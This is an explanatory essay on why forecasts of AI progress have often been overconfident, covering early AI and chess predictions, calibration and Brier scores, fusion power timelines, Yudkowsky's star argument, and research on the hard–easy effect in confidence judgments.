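# Overconfident claims of progress in AI: why hard problems attract them and how to judge them

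## What a progress claim is and how confidence is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) has had a reputation for broken promises for most of its history. Since the 1950s, researchers, companies and journalists have announced that machines could do something remarkable, or would within a few years, and many of those announcements were wrong or decades early. Predictions that a machine would never do something have often been wrong too. A progress claim is a statement that somebody has solved all or part of a problem, or will solve it by some date, and a denial needs the same scrutiny. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that the field's reputation comes from how easily people come to believe they understand intelligence, rather than from the difficulty of the work. Testing that argument requires distinguishing how hard a problem is from how overconfident people are about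 it.

On November 14, 1957, Herbert Simon gave the banquet address at a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. The address was printed as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), by Simon and Allen Newell, who were among the founders of AI research. A blog post, Conversable Economist's *1957* (2020), reprints long extracts, including four predictions for the next ten years: a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing; a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem; critics would find real aesthetic value in computer-written music; and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements.

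Simon and Newell's ten-year deadline for computer chess passed in 1967, with machines still far from beating the world champion. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) recount in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* that programmers could not get a computer to follow the rules of chess until 1958, and that the first program to play as well as an average tournament player came about eight years later. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning champion, in a six-game match in May 1997, almost forty years after the prediction.

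### Kinds of progress claim

The 1957 speech made two kinds of claim that need different checks. The four predictions are forecast claims, about things still to come. Simon also said that machines that think, learn and create already existed, which is an achievement claim that doubters could have checked at the time by examining the programs. He named several: one that learned to tell the letter A from a figure like an O, one that found proofs of mathematical theorems, one that played decent checkers, and one at the University of Illinois that composed music. He also warned that successful examples were "still very few". The evidence was real but fairly modest, and the main point open to argument was whether finding a proof counts as thinking. A forecast claim can't be checked directly until its date arrives, but it then leaves less to argue about.

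Claims also differ in how much of the problem they cover. Computers mastered chess in stages. In late 1988 Deep Thought, a machine that Hsu and three other graduate students had built at Carnegie Mellon University, beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament. Kasparov then beat Deep Thought easily in a two-game match in 1989. Its successor, Deep Blue, lost to Kasparov in 1996 but took one game of the six. In Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue*, Murray Campbell of the Deep Blue team recalls that single win as important because it showed the team they were on the right track. This fairly describes the win as a step toward solving the problem. The headline "Computer beats world champion" would also have been literally true in 1996, but it would have led most readers to believe that the whole problem was solved a year before it was.

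Even the 1997 match did not persuade everyone that Simon and Newell's forecast had come true. Lee Daniel Crocker, in *Re* (1997), an online post about the old predictions, objected that IBM had tuned Deep Blue to beat one man, and that the machine would probably not have survived the preliminary rounds a title challenger has to pass. The objection looks a little pedantic now, but the wording of the forecast allows it, and Simon and Newell could have prevented the dispute by saying in 1957 what would count as fulfilling it.

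Denials are worth sorting in the same way. In January 1988, a reporter asked Kasparov whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000. "No way," he replied, and Larsen lost to a computer ten months later. The next year, in an interview that Chess History's *Chess and Computers* translates from the French, Kasparov went further, saying, "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" The first prediction could have been confirmed in 2000, but the second could only be refuted or remain open, because it had no deadline.

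The mathematician Richard Bellman disputed Simon and Newell's predictions almost immediately. His *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell* opens with a mock "Principle of Optimism", under which would-be prophets never make negative predictions. In *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, Simon and Newell (1958) summarize his complaint as a charge that the predictions were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. Because the predictions covered ten years, calling them incorrect in the first year was also a forecast, and Bellman's was more accurate than theirs on chess.

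### Difficulty, uncertainty and miscalibration

How hard a problem is differs from how uncertain its outcome is, and both differ from how far someone's confidence exceeds their accuracy. Saying that Simon and Newell went wrong because chess was hard conflates the three.

Difficulty is how much work, skill and new knowledge it takes to solve a problem. Uncertainty is how open the outcome remains given the best available evidence. A very hard problem can have a predictable outcome. In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish chess player with the title of International Master, bet the AI pioneer John McCarthy that no program would beat him within ten years. Levy won the bet in 1978. According to Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, he saw no point in playing a formal challenge match before 1977, because none of the programs was good enough. Master-level chess was so far beyond the machines of the day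 that it was safe to predict they would not reach it yet. Most famous unsolved problems are similarly predictable in most years. If a problem has a 2% chance of being solved in any given year, a person who knows nothing about it can predict that it won't be solved that year and be right 98 times in 100.

A coin toss is the opposite case. Getting heads takes no skill or new knowledge, but nobody can predict a fair toss correctly more than half the time.

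Uncertainty about a hard problem is low while the solution is far out of reach, rises as it gets closer, and vanishes once the problem is solved. The members of the Deep Thought team whom IBM hired in late 1989 believed that beating the best human chess players was a few years off, while other researchers thought it was decades away. Even during the final match in 1997, Campbell expected a draw. When Simon and Newell made their prediction, there should have been little doubt that ten years was too short.

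Miscalibration, unlike the other two, is a property of a person or group rather than of the problem. In chess, Simon and Newell were too sure that machines would win soon, Kasparov was too sure that they would not, and Levy was sure and right. Three cases show little about how often each mistake happens, but they do rule out inferring a person's error from the difficulty of the problem alone.

### Calibration, overestimation and overprecision

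A forecaster is calibrated when stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, define this over the long run. When a person gives each of many statements an 80% chance, that person is calibrated if 80% of them come true, overconfident if only 70% do, and underconfident if 95% do. A single miss is therefore little evidence of poor calibration, since somebody who gives statements a 70% chance expects to be wrong three times in ten. But if the same person gives 70% to 10,000 unrelated statements and only 25 turn out true, that person is severely overconfident.

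We also can't learn much from a single correct forecast. At a computer chess tournament in the early 1980s, participants guessed when a program would become world champion. Their guesses ranged from five years to never. Two of them, the Spracklens, guessed fifteen years, which was almost exactly right. With guesses spread that widely, someone was likely to be close, and we would need many more forecasts to tell whether the Spracklens had known something.

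"Overconfidence" covers more than one mistake. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy separate overestimation from overprecision. Overestimation is expecting a better performance or outcome than the one that occurs, as when a student thinks she got five quiz questions right but got three. Overprecision is being too sure of a belief, regardless of the direction of any error. A person who gives date ranges with 90% confidence is overprecise if only half of such ranges contain the true date, even if the dates are too early as often as too late. A third error they discuss, believing oneself better than other people, matters less for progress claims. Simon and Newell overestimated the machines. Kasparov underestimated them and was overprecise about it, which the word "overconfident" alone tends to obscure.

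Moore and Healy ran an experiment that separates the two errors. They gave 82 participants 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each and asked them to spread 100% of probability over the eleven possible scores, paying them more for accurate spreads. On quizzes of medium difficulty, participants barely overestimated their scores, guessing 5.93 on average when they had scored 5.92. Yet their spreads were too narrow at every level of difficulty. Across the whole experiment, ranges that participants held with 90.5% confidence contained the true score only 73.1% of the time. The gap was widest before participants had seen the quiz, when the ranges contained the true score 55.1% of the time, and it shrank to a few points once they had taken it. Forecasts about unsolved problems look much more like the estimates made before seeing the quiz than those made after taking it.

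Trivia quizzes are a long way from professional judgment, so it matters that the same error turns up among people who forecast for a living or stake money on the result:

- The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reports a study of 16,559 economic forecasts since 1968, in which the experts had 53% confidence on average and were right 23% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were right about two times in three.
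- Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, in *Managerial Miscalibration*, collected more than 13,300 forecasts of stock market returns from company executives over ten years. Ranges that should have held the actual return 80% of the time held it 36% of the time.
- Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024) describes work by the economist Marco Del Negro on four decades of professional forecasts. The forecasters were fairly accurate about the near term and too sure of themselves a year or two out.

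Two years is a short horizon for a progress claim. Simon and Newell, for example, were predicting ten years ahead. Lichtenstein and colleagues found an encouraging exception in weather forecasters, who were quite well calibrated. Forecasters give probabilities every day and learn the answer the next day. People who make claims about unsolved problems rarely get that kind of practice.

### The Brier score

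The usual way to put a number on all this also comes from the weather. Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a scoring rule that would not tempt forecasters to say something other than what they believed. The Brier score, in its modern form for yes-or-no events, is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = average of (f − x)²

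Here f is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Zero is perfect and 1 is as bad as possible. (Brier added up the gaps for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so the scores in the 1950 paper are twice as large.)

Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events a 90% chance and six of them happen. Each event that happens adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the total, and each of the other four adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 3.30, for an average score of 0.33. If the forecaster had said 60% every time, the six events that happened would have added 0.16 each and the other four 0.36 each, for an average score of 0.24.

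A little algebra shows where the difference comes from. If a share p of the events happen and the forecaster says f every time, the score equals

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term, uncertainty, is largest when p is one half and close to zero when p is near zero or one. The second term, miscalibration, is zero only when f equals p, which is why the rule rewards honesty. The formula has no separate term for how difficult the problem is.

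| Forecast | What happens | Uncertainty | Miscalibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on each of ten events | six happen | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 60% on each of the same ten | six happen | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| 50% on each of ten coin tosses | five heads | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| 12% on each of 100 long shots | two happen | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The coin tosser scores 0.25 without being overconfident. The person betting on long shots was badly overconfident, expecting twelve successes and getting two, but still has by far the best score in the table because long shots are easy to predict. A raw Brier score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how uncertain the questions were. Comparing it with the score from always stating the base rate (the share of similar past cases that came true) partly corrects for this.

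A forecaster can also be perfectly calibrated without knowing much about which events will happen. Suppose ten of twenty events happen. A forecaster who gives each one a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A better-informed forecaster might give 80% to ten events, of which eight happen, and 20% to the other ten, of which two happen. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but gets a better score, 0.16. The improvement of 0.09 comes from what the meteorologist Allan Murphy called resolution, the ability to sort likelier events from less likely ones. Lichtenstein and colleagues set out Murphy's method for splitting any Brier score into uncertainty, miscalibration and resolution. Brier had already found some resolution alongside poor calibration in a run of 85 rain forecasts. Rain was more common when the forecaster gave it a higher probability, which showed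 some skill, but it rained only about half the time when the forecaster put the chance at 80% or more.

This arithmetic cannot settle how overconfident Simon and Newell were about chess, because they gave no probability. If they privately meant 90%, the penalty for the miss is 0.81; if they meant 60%, it is 0.36. A single forecast cannot show which they meant. They may not have meant a probability at all, and a listener in 1957 had no way to tell whether the prediction was an estimate or an attempt to motivate the field. Hans Berliner, a chess master and computer scientist who later worked at Simon's university, recalls in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* that Simon defended such predictions as a way to galvanize a field toward important goals. In a 1998 email exchange, Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Simon called the four predictions "a highly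 successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again in the same position.

The listener could, however, have asked what evidence supported the forecast. Berliner, a strong chess player, had read about the program behind it and laughed. The program had never played a tournament game, and it showed serious weaknesses even against the opponents it had faced. False confidence is confidence that exceeds what a person's evidence and record can support, and Berliner could see it here without waiting ten years for the result.

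## Whether difficulty explains broken promises

Yudkowsky objects to the usual explanation for AI's many missed deadlines, which is that the subject is difficult. The objection is a single paragraph at the start of "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The paragraph was already in a 2006 draft (Yudkowsky, 2006).

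### The star argument

The paragraph runs roughly as follows:

1. AI is hard.
2. AI has a reputation for making huge promises and then failing to deliver.
3. Building a star out of hydrogen is hard too.
4. Stellar astronomy has no reputation for promising to build stars and failing.
5. So the difficulty of AI does not explain its reputation.
6. The explanation is that people very easily come to think they know far more about AI than they do.

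Yudkowsky cares about this because of safety. Somebody who knows they can't yet build a friendly AI can wait, but somebody who wrongly believes they can may go ahead. He says the problem seems unusually acute in AI but doesn't treat it as unique to the field, and he quotes the biologist Jacques Monod's remark that everybody thinks he understands evolution. Later in the chapter he blames the field's embarrassing history on "the mysterious ease of acquiring erroneous beliefs about what a given AI design accomplishes", and suggests that our habit of picturing other minds as human may partly explain that ease.

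The first four steps are hard to dispute. Step 5 refutes the claim that every hard field ends up with a reputation for broken promises, since one exception is enough. But it doesn't show that difficulty plays no part, because difficulty could still lead to broken promises in fields where people make them. Astronomers study stars but have never offered to build one, so they had no such promise to break.

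The number of promises a field breaks equals the number it makes times the share that fail. Astronomers make no promises to build stars, so they break none, no matter how hard the job is. But if two fields each promise ten results, and the harder one misses eight deadlines while the easier one misses two, difficulty may well explain the gap, and the astronomy example has no bearing on it.

Yudkowsky could reply that astronomers don't promise to build stars because they know they can't, and that AI researchers would have kept quiet too if they had understood how hard their subject was. People promise less when they know a problem is hard, so difficulty leads to broken promises only when they overlook it. This seems basically right, and it saves most of the argument, because the reputation comes from a gap between how hard the work is and how hard people make it sound. But step 6 gives only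 one cause of that gap, and the comparison with astronomy doesn't rule out two others. People can also promise more than they believe because promises bring in money, and the public can remember the failures and forget everything else.

### Fusion power

A fairer comparison would be with a hard field that did make promises. Fusion power is the obvious candidate, since it is about as close as anyone has come to trying to build a star. Fusion researchers make light nuclei merge, as hydrogen nuclei do in the sun, and hope to generate electricity from the energy this releases. They and their sponsors have been making bold claims since the 1950s:

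- On March 24, 1951, the Argentine president Juan Perón announced that his country had achieved controlled fusion, and predicted that energy would soon be on sale in bottles. As Inference recounts, he cancelled the program a year later, and the results turned out to be fraudulent.
- In 1955 Homi Bhabha, the chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission, predicted fusion electricity in a couple of decades. According to Modern Power Systems, a reporter at the next conference in the series asked how much longer it would take, and Bhabha answered, "Twenty minus two."
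- In February 1968 a magazine item ran under the heading "Power within 30 years" and quoted a scientist who thought full-scale development could begin within five. The magazine reprinted it half a century later in Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy*.

Bhabha's forecast came due in the mid-1970s and the 1968 forecast in 1998, but there was no working fusion power station by either date. By 1998, people were joking that fusion was always 30 years away. Popik, in *Nuclear fusion is just 30 years away—and always will be*, traces the joke to a 1990 issue of BusinessWeek, in which the physicist Robert L. Park repeated it as something people already said.

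So fusion researchers who made promises did acquire a reputation much like AI's. This weakens step 6 but doesn't refute it. Physicists had worked out in the 1930s how stars fuse hydrogen, so fusion researchers had a sound theory of the process they wanted to reproduce, while AI researchers had nothing comparable. Nor did anyone mistake what fusion researchers were building for a human mind. A defender of Yudkowsky could say that fusion researchers still overestimated how much they knew about containing the hot gas. That's probably true, but it makes his claim more about ambitious engineering in general and less specific to AI.

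The Apollo program would have been a better example for Yudkowsky than astronomy. In 1961 President Kennedy proposed landing a man on the Moon by the end of the decade. The job was extremely hard, but NASA did it in July 1969. Difficulty alone is therefore not enough to cause a broken promise. The engineers knew fairly well what they would need to build, and the government paid for it.

A single missed date might be bad luck, but fusion's record looks worse because the dates kept moving. Turchi (2022) writes in *Fusion power's future* that, in sixty years around the field, he heard countless briefings and promises that put the reactor ten years away when the research programs were ten years old, twenty years away when they were twenty, and thirty years away when they were thirty. A receding date isn't always irrational. If a reactor had a one-in-thirty chance of arriving each year, however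 long people had been working on it, the average wait would be thirty years in 1960 and still thirty years in 1990. But a research program is supposed to bring its goal closer, and the people briefing Turchi were promising reactors rather than estimating the yearly chance of getting one.

The joke may also be out of date. Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, collected 45 publications from 1985 to 2022 that said how far off fusion was, and fitted curves to the answers. For a first demonstration plant feeding the grid, the expected wait went up and then came down. Adding the wait to the year gives the date that people were expecting at the time:

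| Year | Expected wait | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 years | 2011 |
| 2002 | 28.3 years | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 years | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 years | 2040 |

The expected date slipped by 19 years in the first decade and by almost ten in the second, and then stopped slipping. That would be a real improvement, but the numbers are a bit shaky. The curve accounts for only a third of the variation in the answers, a straight line through the same data shows no significant trend, and the search for publications was not systematic. Some of the data points also come from the joke itself. For example, a 2021 remark that a working reactor is "always just 30 years away" was counted as a forecast of thirty years.

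### Incentives and selective memory

Step 6 attributes the gap to mistaken beliefs. The rival explanation is that researchers and officials announce dates they know are too early, because funders rarely pay for something due in fifty years.

Fusion gives this some support. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), a US energy secretary presented the energy balance of a laser experiment at Livermore, a national laboratory in California, without counting the energy needed to make the laser beams. With that included, the fusion output was about one percent of the input. Her government had set a goal of commercial fusion within a decade, and the Energy Department later featured the experiment in a promotional video. The omission does not undermine the science, but it matters a great deal to anyone hoping to sell electricity. Private companies are even more optimistic. Three out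 of four expected to generate fusion power during the 2030s, according to an industry survey that Takeda and colleagues cite, while the British government was planning to complete its own plant by 2040. The difference could arise because companies need investors or because people who expect fusion soon are the most likely to found fusion companies, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

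In AI, the evidence is mixed on whether incentives are the main cause. Simon defended the 1957 predictions as a way to galvanize the field, which suggests that he chose at least some of his words for effect. But John McCarthy bet his own money on chess programs against David Levy and lost, and people don't usually do that for publicity alone. The general test is to compare what people say in public with what they say when they have more to gain from an accurate answer than from an exciting one. If the private forecasts are just as far off, incentives can't be the main cause.

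People remember bold forecasts that fail better than cautious ones that hold up. In 1989, when one author in Takeda and colleagues' sample was putting fusion energy ten or twenty years away, a US committee wrote that large-scale commercial use would come in 2015 at the very earliest and probably in 2030 or later. If most forecasters in a field are like the committee and a few are like Perón, the field can have a terrible reputation despite a decent record. The remembered failures are still real, though, and Bhabha did say two decades. To find out how much of a reputation is deserved, someone has to collect all the forecasts made at a given time, including the dull ones, before looking at which came true.

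### Yudkowsky's own early forecasts

If it is very easy to overestimate one's understanding of AI, the person who pointed this out should be at risk too. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, made a case that he was. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, was arguing against a habit in the AI safety community of adopting Yudkowsky's very high estimates of the risk from AI on trust. The post gives several examples of what Garfinkel considers dramatic and overconfident claims:

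- In an essay last updated in 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010", and he expected it to lead to human extinction by default.
- In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that would pass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". His institute was also designing a programming language for the purpose, called Flare, and its documentation promised that Flare would solve problems no other language realistically could.
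- In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he pictured a small group with a few deep insights writing an AI that would improve its own code and rapidly transform the world, without needing much computing power. Huge amounts of computing power and data have been central to AI progress since then, which fits Hanson's side better.
- By his own recollection, Yudkowsky put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 50% in the early 2010s, on the strength of arguments that Garfinkel thinks had important gaps.

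The nanotechnology date and the 2001 forecast clearly failed. Whether the other two examples count as failures depends on how one reads the debate and the arguments, as Garfinkel acknowledges. He also calls the whole set cherry-picked and says that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. The list is therefore not a measure of how often Yudkowsky is wrong, but it does show that he made some very confident technological forecasts that failed badly.

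In a long reply to the post, one commenter agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident but rejected most of what Garfinkel concluded from it. The commenter argued that people with better records have mostly avoided big claims, and that in new territory "a mixed track record is the price of entry". The commenter valued pioneers mainly for showing which ideas deserve attention, and thought readers should discount Yudkowsky's probabilities, perhaps by half, but still give his overall picture substantial weight. Garfinkel answered that being innovative and being well calibrated are separate qualities, and that the community now needed good calibration because it had already agreed to take AI risk seriously and was arguing about how large the risk is.

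Another commenter pointed out that the exact probability can matter a lot. Work on preventing engineered pandemics matters for humanity's survival only if AI doesn't kill everyone first. A 50% chance of AI catastrophe halves the value of that work for survival, and a 99.99% chance, the figure the commenter attributed to Yudkowsky, divides it by ten thousand. The first commenter's defense therefore works well for someone choosing what to read but much less well for someone dividing up a budget.

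None of this refutes the star argument, whose merit doesn't depend on who wrote it. If anything, Flare illustrates step 6. The nanotechnology forecast is a bigger problem for it, because it suggests that a person who overestimates his grasp of AI may do the same with other technologies. The overconfidence might then come from the forecaster, or from speculative technology generally, and only partly from anything peculiar to intelligence.

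### The hard–easy effect

Case histories can't isolate the effect of difficulty, because nobody can rerun the history of AI with an easier problem. Experimenters can at least vary how hard a quiz is, as Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff did in a set of experiments published in 1977. Participants chose between two answers to a question and then stated the probability, from 50% to 100%, that they had chosen correctly.

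Two of the tasks were close to impossible. In one, participants judged whether European or Asian children had drawn small sketches, and got 53% right. In the other, they studied stock market charts, predicted whether each stock would be up or down three weeks later, and got 47% right. They did about as well as they would have by guessing, and their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. A little knowledge helped in another task, where two more groups studied ten examples of handwriting and then judged whether Europeans or Americans had written other samples. The group with labeled examples got 71% right and was much better calibrated than the group with unlabeled examples, which got 51%.

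Across 16 experiments, average accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, while average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. The two had a correlation of 0.91, so people did notice when questions were hard, but they didn't adjust their confidence enough. As a result, they were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which is called the hard–easy effect.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff first saw the pattern when they sorted the questions in a long test into hard and easy ones after people had answered them, a method that can produce patterns by accident. So they gave a 50-question hard test to 48 people and an easy one to 45 others, and got nearly the same result. To check whether expertise helps, they gave graduate students in psychology 50 questions about psychology and 50 about general knowledge. The students got 76% right on each set and were no better calibrated in their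 own field than outside it. Experts may be well calibrated on questions they find easy, but this experiment gives no reason to expect them to know the limits of their knowledge.

At face value, this result counts against Yudkowsky, because difficulty alone seems to produce overconfidence even in tasks where nobody has an illusion of deep understanding or a grant to win. Two objections weaken this evidence.

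### How much of the effect is real

The first objection is to how the questions are chosen. Lichtenstein and colleagues had themselves warned about deceptive ones, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. A person who associates potatoes with Ireland will confidently give the wrong answer, although the same kind of association gives the right answer to most questions about food. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues argued in 1991 that quiz writers include too many such questions because they like surprising facts. Their remedy was to define a natural set, such as all German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, and draw questions from it at random.

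Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, tested the idea using results from 130 groups of participants. In the 95 groups whose questions the experimenters had chosen in the usual way, average confidence was 73% and accuracy was 64%. In the 35 groups with randomly drawn questions, confidence was again 73%, but accuracy was 72%. Nearly all the overconfidence disappeared when the questions were representative.

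Critics had already objected that randomly drawn questions are simply easier, so Juslin and colleagues compared chosen and random sets that were equally hard, on which participants got about 65% right. Overconfidence was 10 percentage points with chosen questions and 5 with random ones. Selection therefore seems to account for about half of the overconfidence on hard questions.

Selecting the questions this way is a flaw in the quiz method, but famous unsolved problems really are a selected sample, because the approaches that work on ordinary problems have failed on them. A researcher whose instincts are well calibrated for ordinary problems can therefore be overconfident about a famous one, for the same reason that quiz-takers get the potato question wrong.

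The second objection is statistical. Overconfidence is average confidence minus the share of correct answers, so good luck lowers it and bad luck raises it. Suppose a person is 70% confident in every answer and has a 70% chance of getting each one right. She takes two ten-question tests and gets eight right on the first and six on the second. The first test then looks easy and she looks underconfident by ten points, while the second looks hard and she looks overconfident by ten points, even though her confidence was accurate on both.

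The limits of the confidence scale have a similar effect. When confidence can't go below 50%, somebody who gets half the answers right by guessing can only be well calibrated or overconfident. Juslin and colleagues corrected for both problems in 17 of their own representative data sets. Before the correction, overconfidence was about six points higher on a test where people got ten points fewer right. After the correction, it was two points higher, and the margin of error included zero.

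A more general proof comes from Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* (2009). Write d for the share of correct answers on a test and f for average confidence. The covariance between accuracy and overconfidence is then

cov(d, f − d) = cov(d, f) − var(d)

The hard–easy effect appears whenever this is negative, which happens if a ten-point difference in accuracy between tests comes with, on average, less than a ten-point difference in confidence. Almost everybody meets that condition, including people who answer at random and people who are perfectly calibrated on every question, like the woman with the two tests. Merkle also worked out how noisy stated confidence would have to be for the effect to disappear. With true probabilities spread evenly over the scale, the noise would need a variance of about 0.167, but estimates from real experiments range from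 0.015 to 0.03.

So a hard–easy effect alone is no evidence of how people think. Its size can still be informative, because luck evens out over many tests. In Moore and Healy's experiment, each participant took six easy and six hard quizzes. On the easy ones, they averaged 8.86 out of ten and thought they had scored 8.64. On the hard ones, they averaged 0.71 and thought they had scored 1.50. Lucky guesses don't explain a pattern across almost a thousand quizzes. A score near zero leaves more room to overestimate than to underestimate, which may explain some of the error on the hard quizzes. But Moore and Healy's explanation is that people overestimate themselves on hard tasks because they are reasoning sensibly.

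### How a rational person can overestimate

Suppose a woman has just taken a quiz and doesn't know her score. She can estimate it from what she expected beforehand and her impression of how it went. Moore and Healy treat her score as the sum of how easy the quiz is for everybody and how well she does compared with others. They treat her impression as her true score plus random error.

Let m be the score she expected. Let Q be the variance in how easy quizzes are, P the variance between people, and N the variance of the error in her impression. (A variance measures how widely something is spread around its average.) Before thinking about how the quiz went, she believes that her score x follows a bell curve around m with variance Q + P. If her true score is x, her impression y follows a bell curve around x with variance N. Bayes' rule tells her to multiply the two curves:

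exp[−(x − m)² / 2(Q + P)] × exp[−(y − x)² / 2N]

The product is another bell curve, and her best estimate is at its peak. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives (x − m)/(Q + P) = (y − x)/N, and solving for x gives

best estimate = [N × m + (Q + P) × y] / (Q + P + N)

This is a weighted average of what she expected and what she felt. The noisier her impression, the more weight her expectation gets.

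Say she expected 5 out of 10, with Q = 4, P = 2 and N = 3. The quiz turns out to be hard, her true score is 2, and her impression is accurate, so y is also 2. Her best estimate is (3 × 5 + 6 × 2)/9 = 3. She overestimates by a point, which is reasonable given what she knows, because such a low impression could be partly wrong. If her true score and her impression are both 8, she estimates (3 × 5 + 6 × 8)/9 = 7 and underestimates by a point.

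She can also guess how other people did. Her impression is three points below what she expected. The total variance in impressions is 9, and 4 of that comes from the quiz itself, so she attributes four ninths of the shortfall to the quiz. Her estimate of their score is 5 − 3 × 4/9, or about 3.7. After an easy quiz, it would be about 6.3.

| True score | Her estimate of her own score | Her error | Her estimate for others |
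|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | +1 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 8 | 7 | −1 | 6.3 |

The model predicts that people will overestimate their score on a hard quiz while believing they did worse than others. Moore and Healy's participants did both. After adjusting for how others had done, they rated themselves 1.36 points too low against another test-taker on hard quizzes and 0.48 points too high on easy ones. A simple bias toward thinking well of oneself would not make people overestimate their score and underrate themselves against others on the same quiz.

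In this model, difficulty causes overestimates only when it is unexpected. If the woman had expected a 2 and scored a 2, she would have estimated 2. Yudkowsky used the star to make a similar point. Everybody expects building a star to be hopeless, so nobody overestimates their progress. AI researchers in 1957 had a few impressive programs and no experience of how hard the rest would be, so a reasonable person in their position could have expected too much.

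The model also shows why it is risky to reason backwards from disappointing fields. Anyone who collects the tasks that proved harder than expected will find overestimation in most of them, even if every forecaster was rational, and will miss the tasks that proved easier, where people expected too little. AI was a natural example of broken promises in 2008 because it had disappointed people.

A rational person should not keep making the same mistake. In the worked example, her error is a third of the gap between the score she expected and the score she got. If a run of hard quizzes lowers her expectation from 5 to 3.5, she overestimates a true score of 2 by half a point, and once she expects 2, she no longer overestimates it.

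Moore and Healy were pessimistic about feedback because they thought people who already reason correctly have little to improve. Overestimation on hard quizzes fell from 1.15 points in the first round of three quizzes to 0.63 in the sixth round, though there was no statistically significant steady trend. But each round contained an easy, a medium and a hard quiz in random order, so participants could rarely tell which kind was coming. Participants began by expecting to score 5.36 on average, close to the average of about 5.2 over all the quizzes, so there was almost nothing for feedback to correct.

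A field that works on one stubborn problem for decades is more like somebody who takes a hard quiz every time. Its members should learn to expect low scores. Turchi's fusion briefers did learn something, since their estimates grew from ten years to twenty and then thirty, but for decades they didn't learn enough. Slow feedback is part of the reason, because a person who makes twenty-year forecasts sees the results of one or two in a career. Still, anyone can look up the previous generation's forecasts. Ordinary caution about noisy impressions can't be the whole cause of overestimation that lasts that long. Incentives could keep it going, and so could the false sense of understanding that Yudkowsky proposed.

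The model also fails to explain overprecision. It implies that the woman who scored 2 and estimated 3 should know that her estimate is rough. By the same arithmetic, the estimate's variance is 6 × 3/9 = 2, so her 90% range should run from about 0.7 to 5.3, which includes her true score. Moore and Healy concede that their theory does little to explain why their participants' ranges were too narrow.

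## What AI forecasters predicted and what happened

AI's reputation for overpromising rests on a fairly small stock of quotations, usually starting with one from a 1955 grant proposal. In it, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester asked for money to bring ten men to Dartmouth College for two months the following summer. They thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance over the summer on problems such as getting machines to use language or improve themselves. The proposal gave the field its name, but the workshop disappointed McCarthy. Fifty years later, he said the main reason was that AI is harder than they had thought (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016, *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*).

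In 1973 James Lighthill, a specialist in fluid dynamics, reviewed AI research for Britain's Science Research Council. He concluded that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised, and the government relied on his report when it stopped funding AI research at all but two universities. The hopes and the disappointment were real, but a grant application and a hostile review are weak evidence of what most researchers expected.

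### The optimists everyone quotes

Muehlhauser, who was studying AI timelines for a grant-making foundation, tracked down many of the best-known early forecasts and read them in context. Some were as bold as their reputation. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. His guess assumed that someone would manage it within a century. By 1970 he expected a machine that could outthink any human around 1994, give or take ten years. Even the late ends of his ranges were far too early, so his forecasts were overprecise as well as optimistic. Minsky wrote in 1967 that people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

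Other famous forecasts are weaker evidence. Simon wrongly predicted in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. Muehlhauser points out that in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. This softens the forecast less than Muehlhauser suggests, because even if machines were better at everything, people would have a comparative advantage in the work where the machines' lead was smallest.

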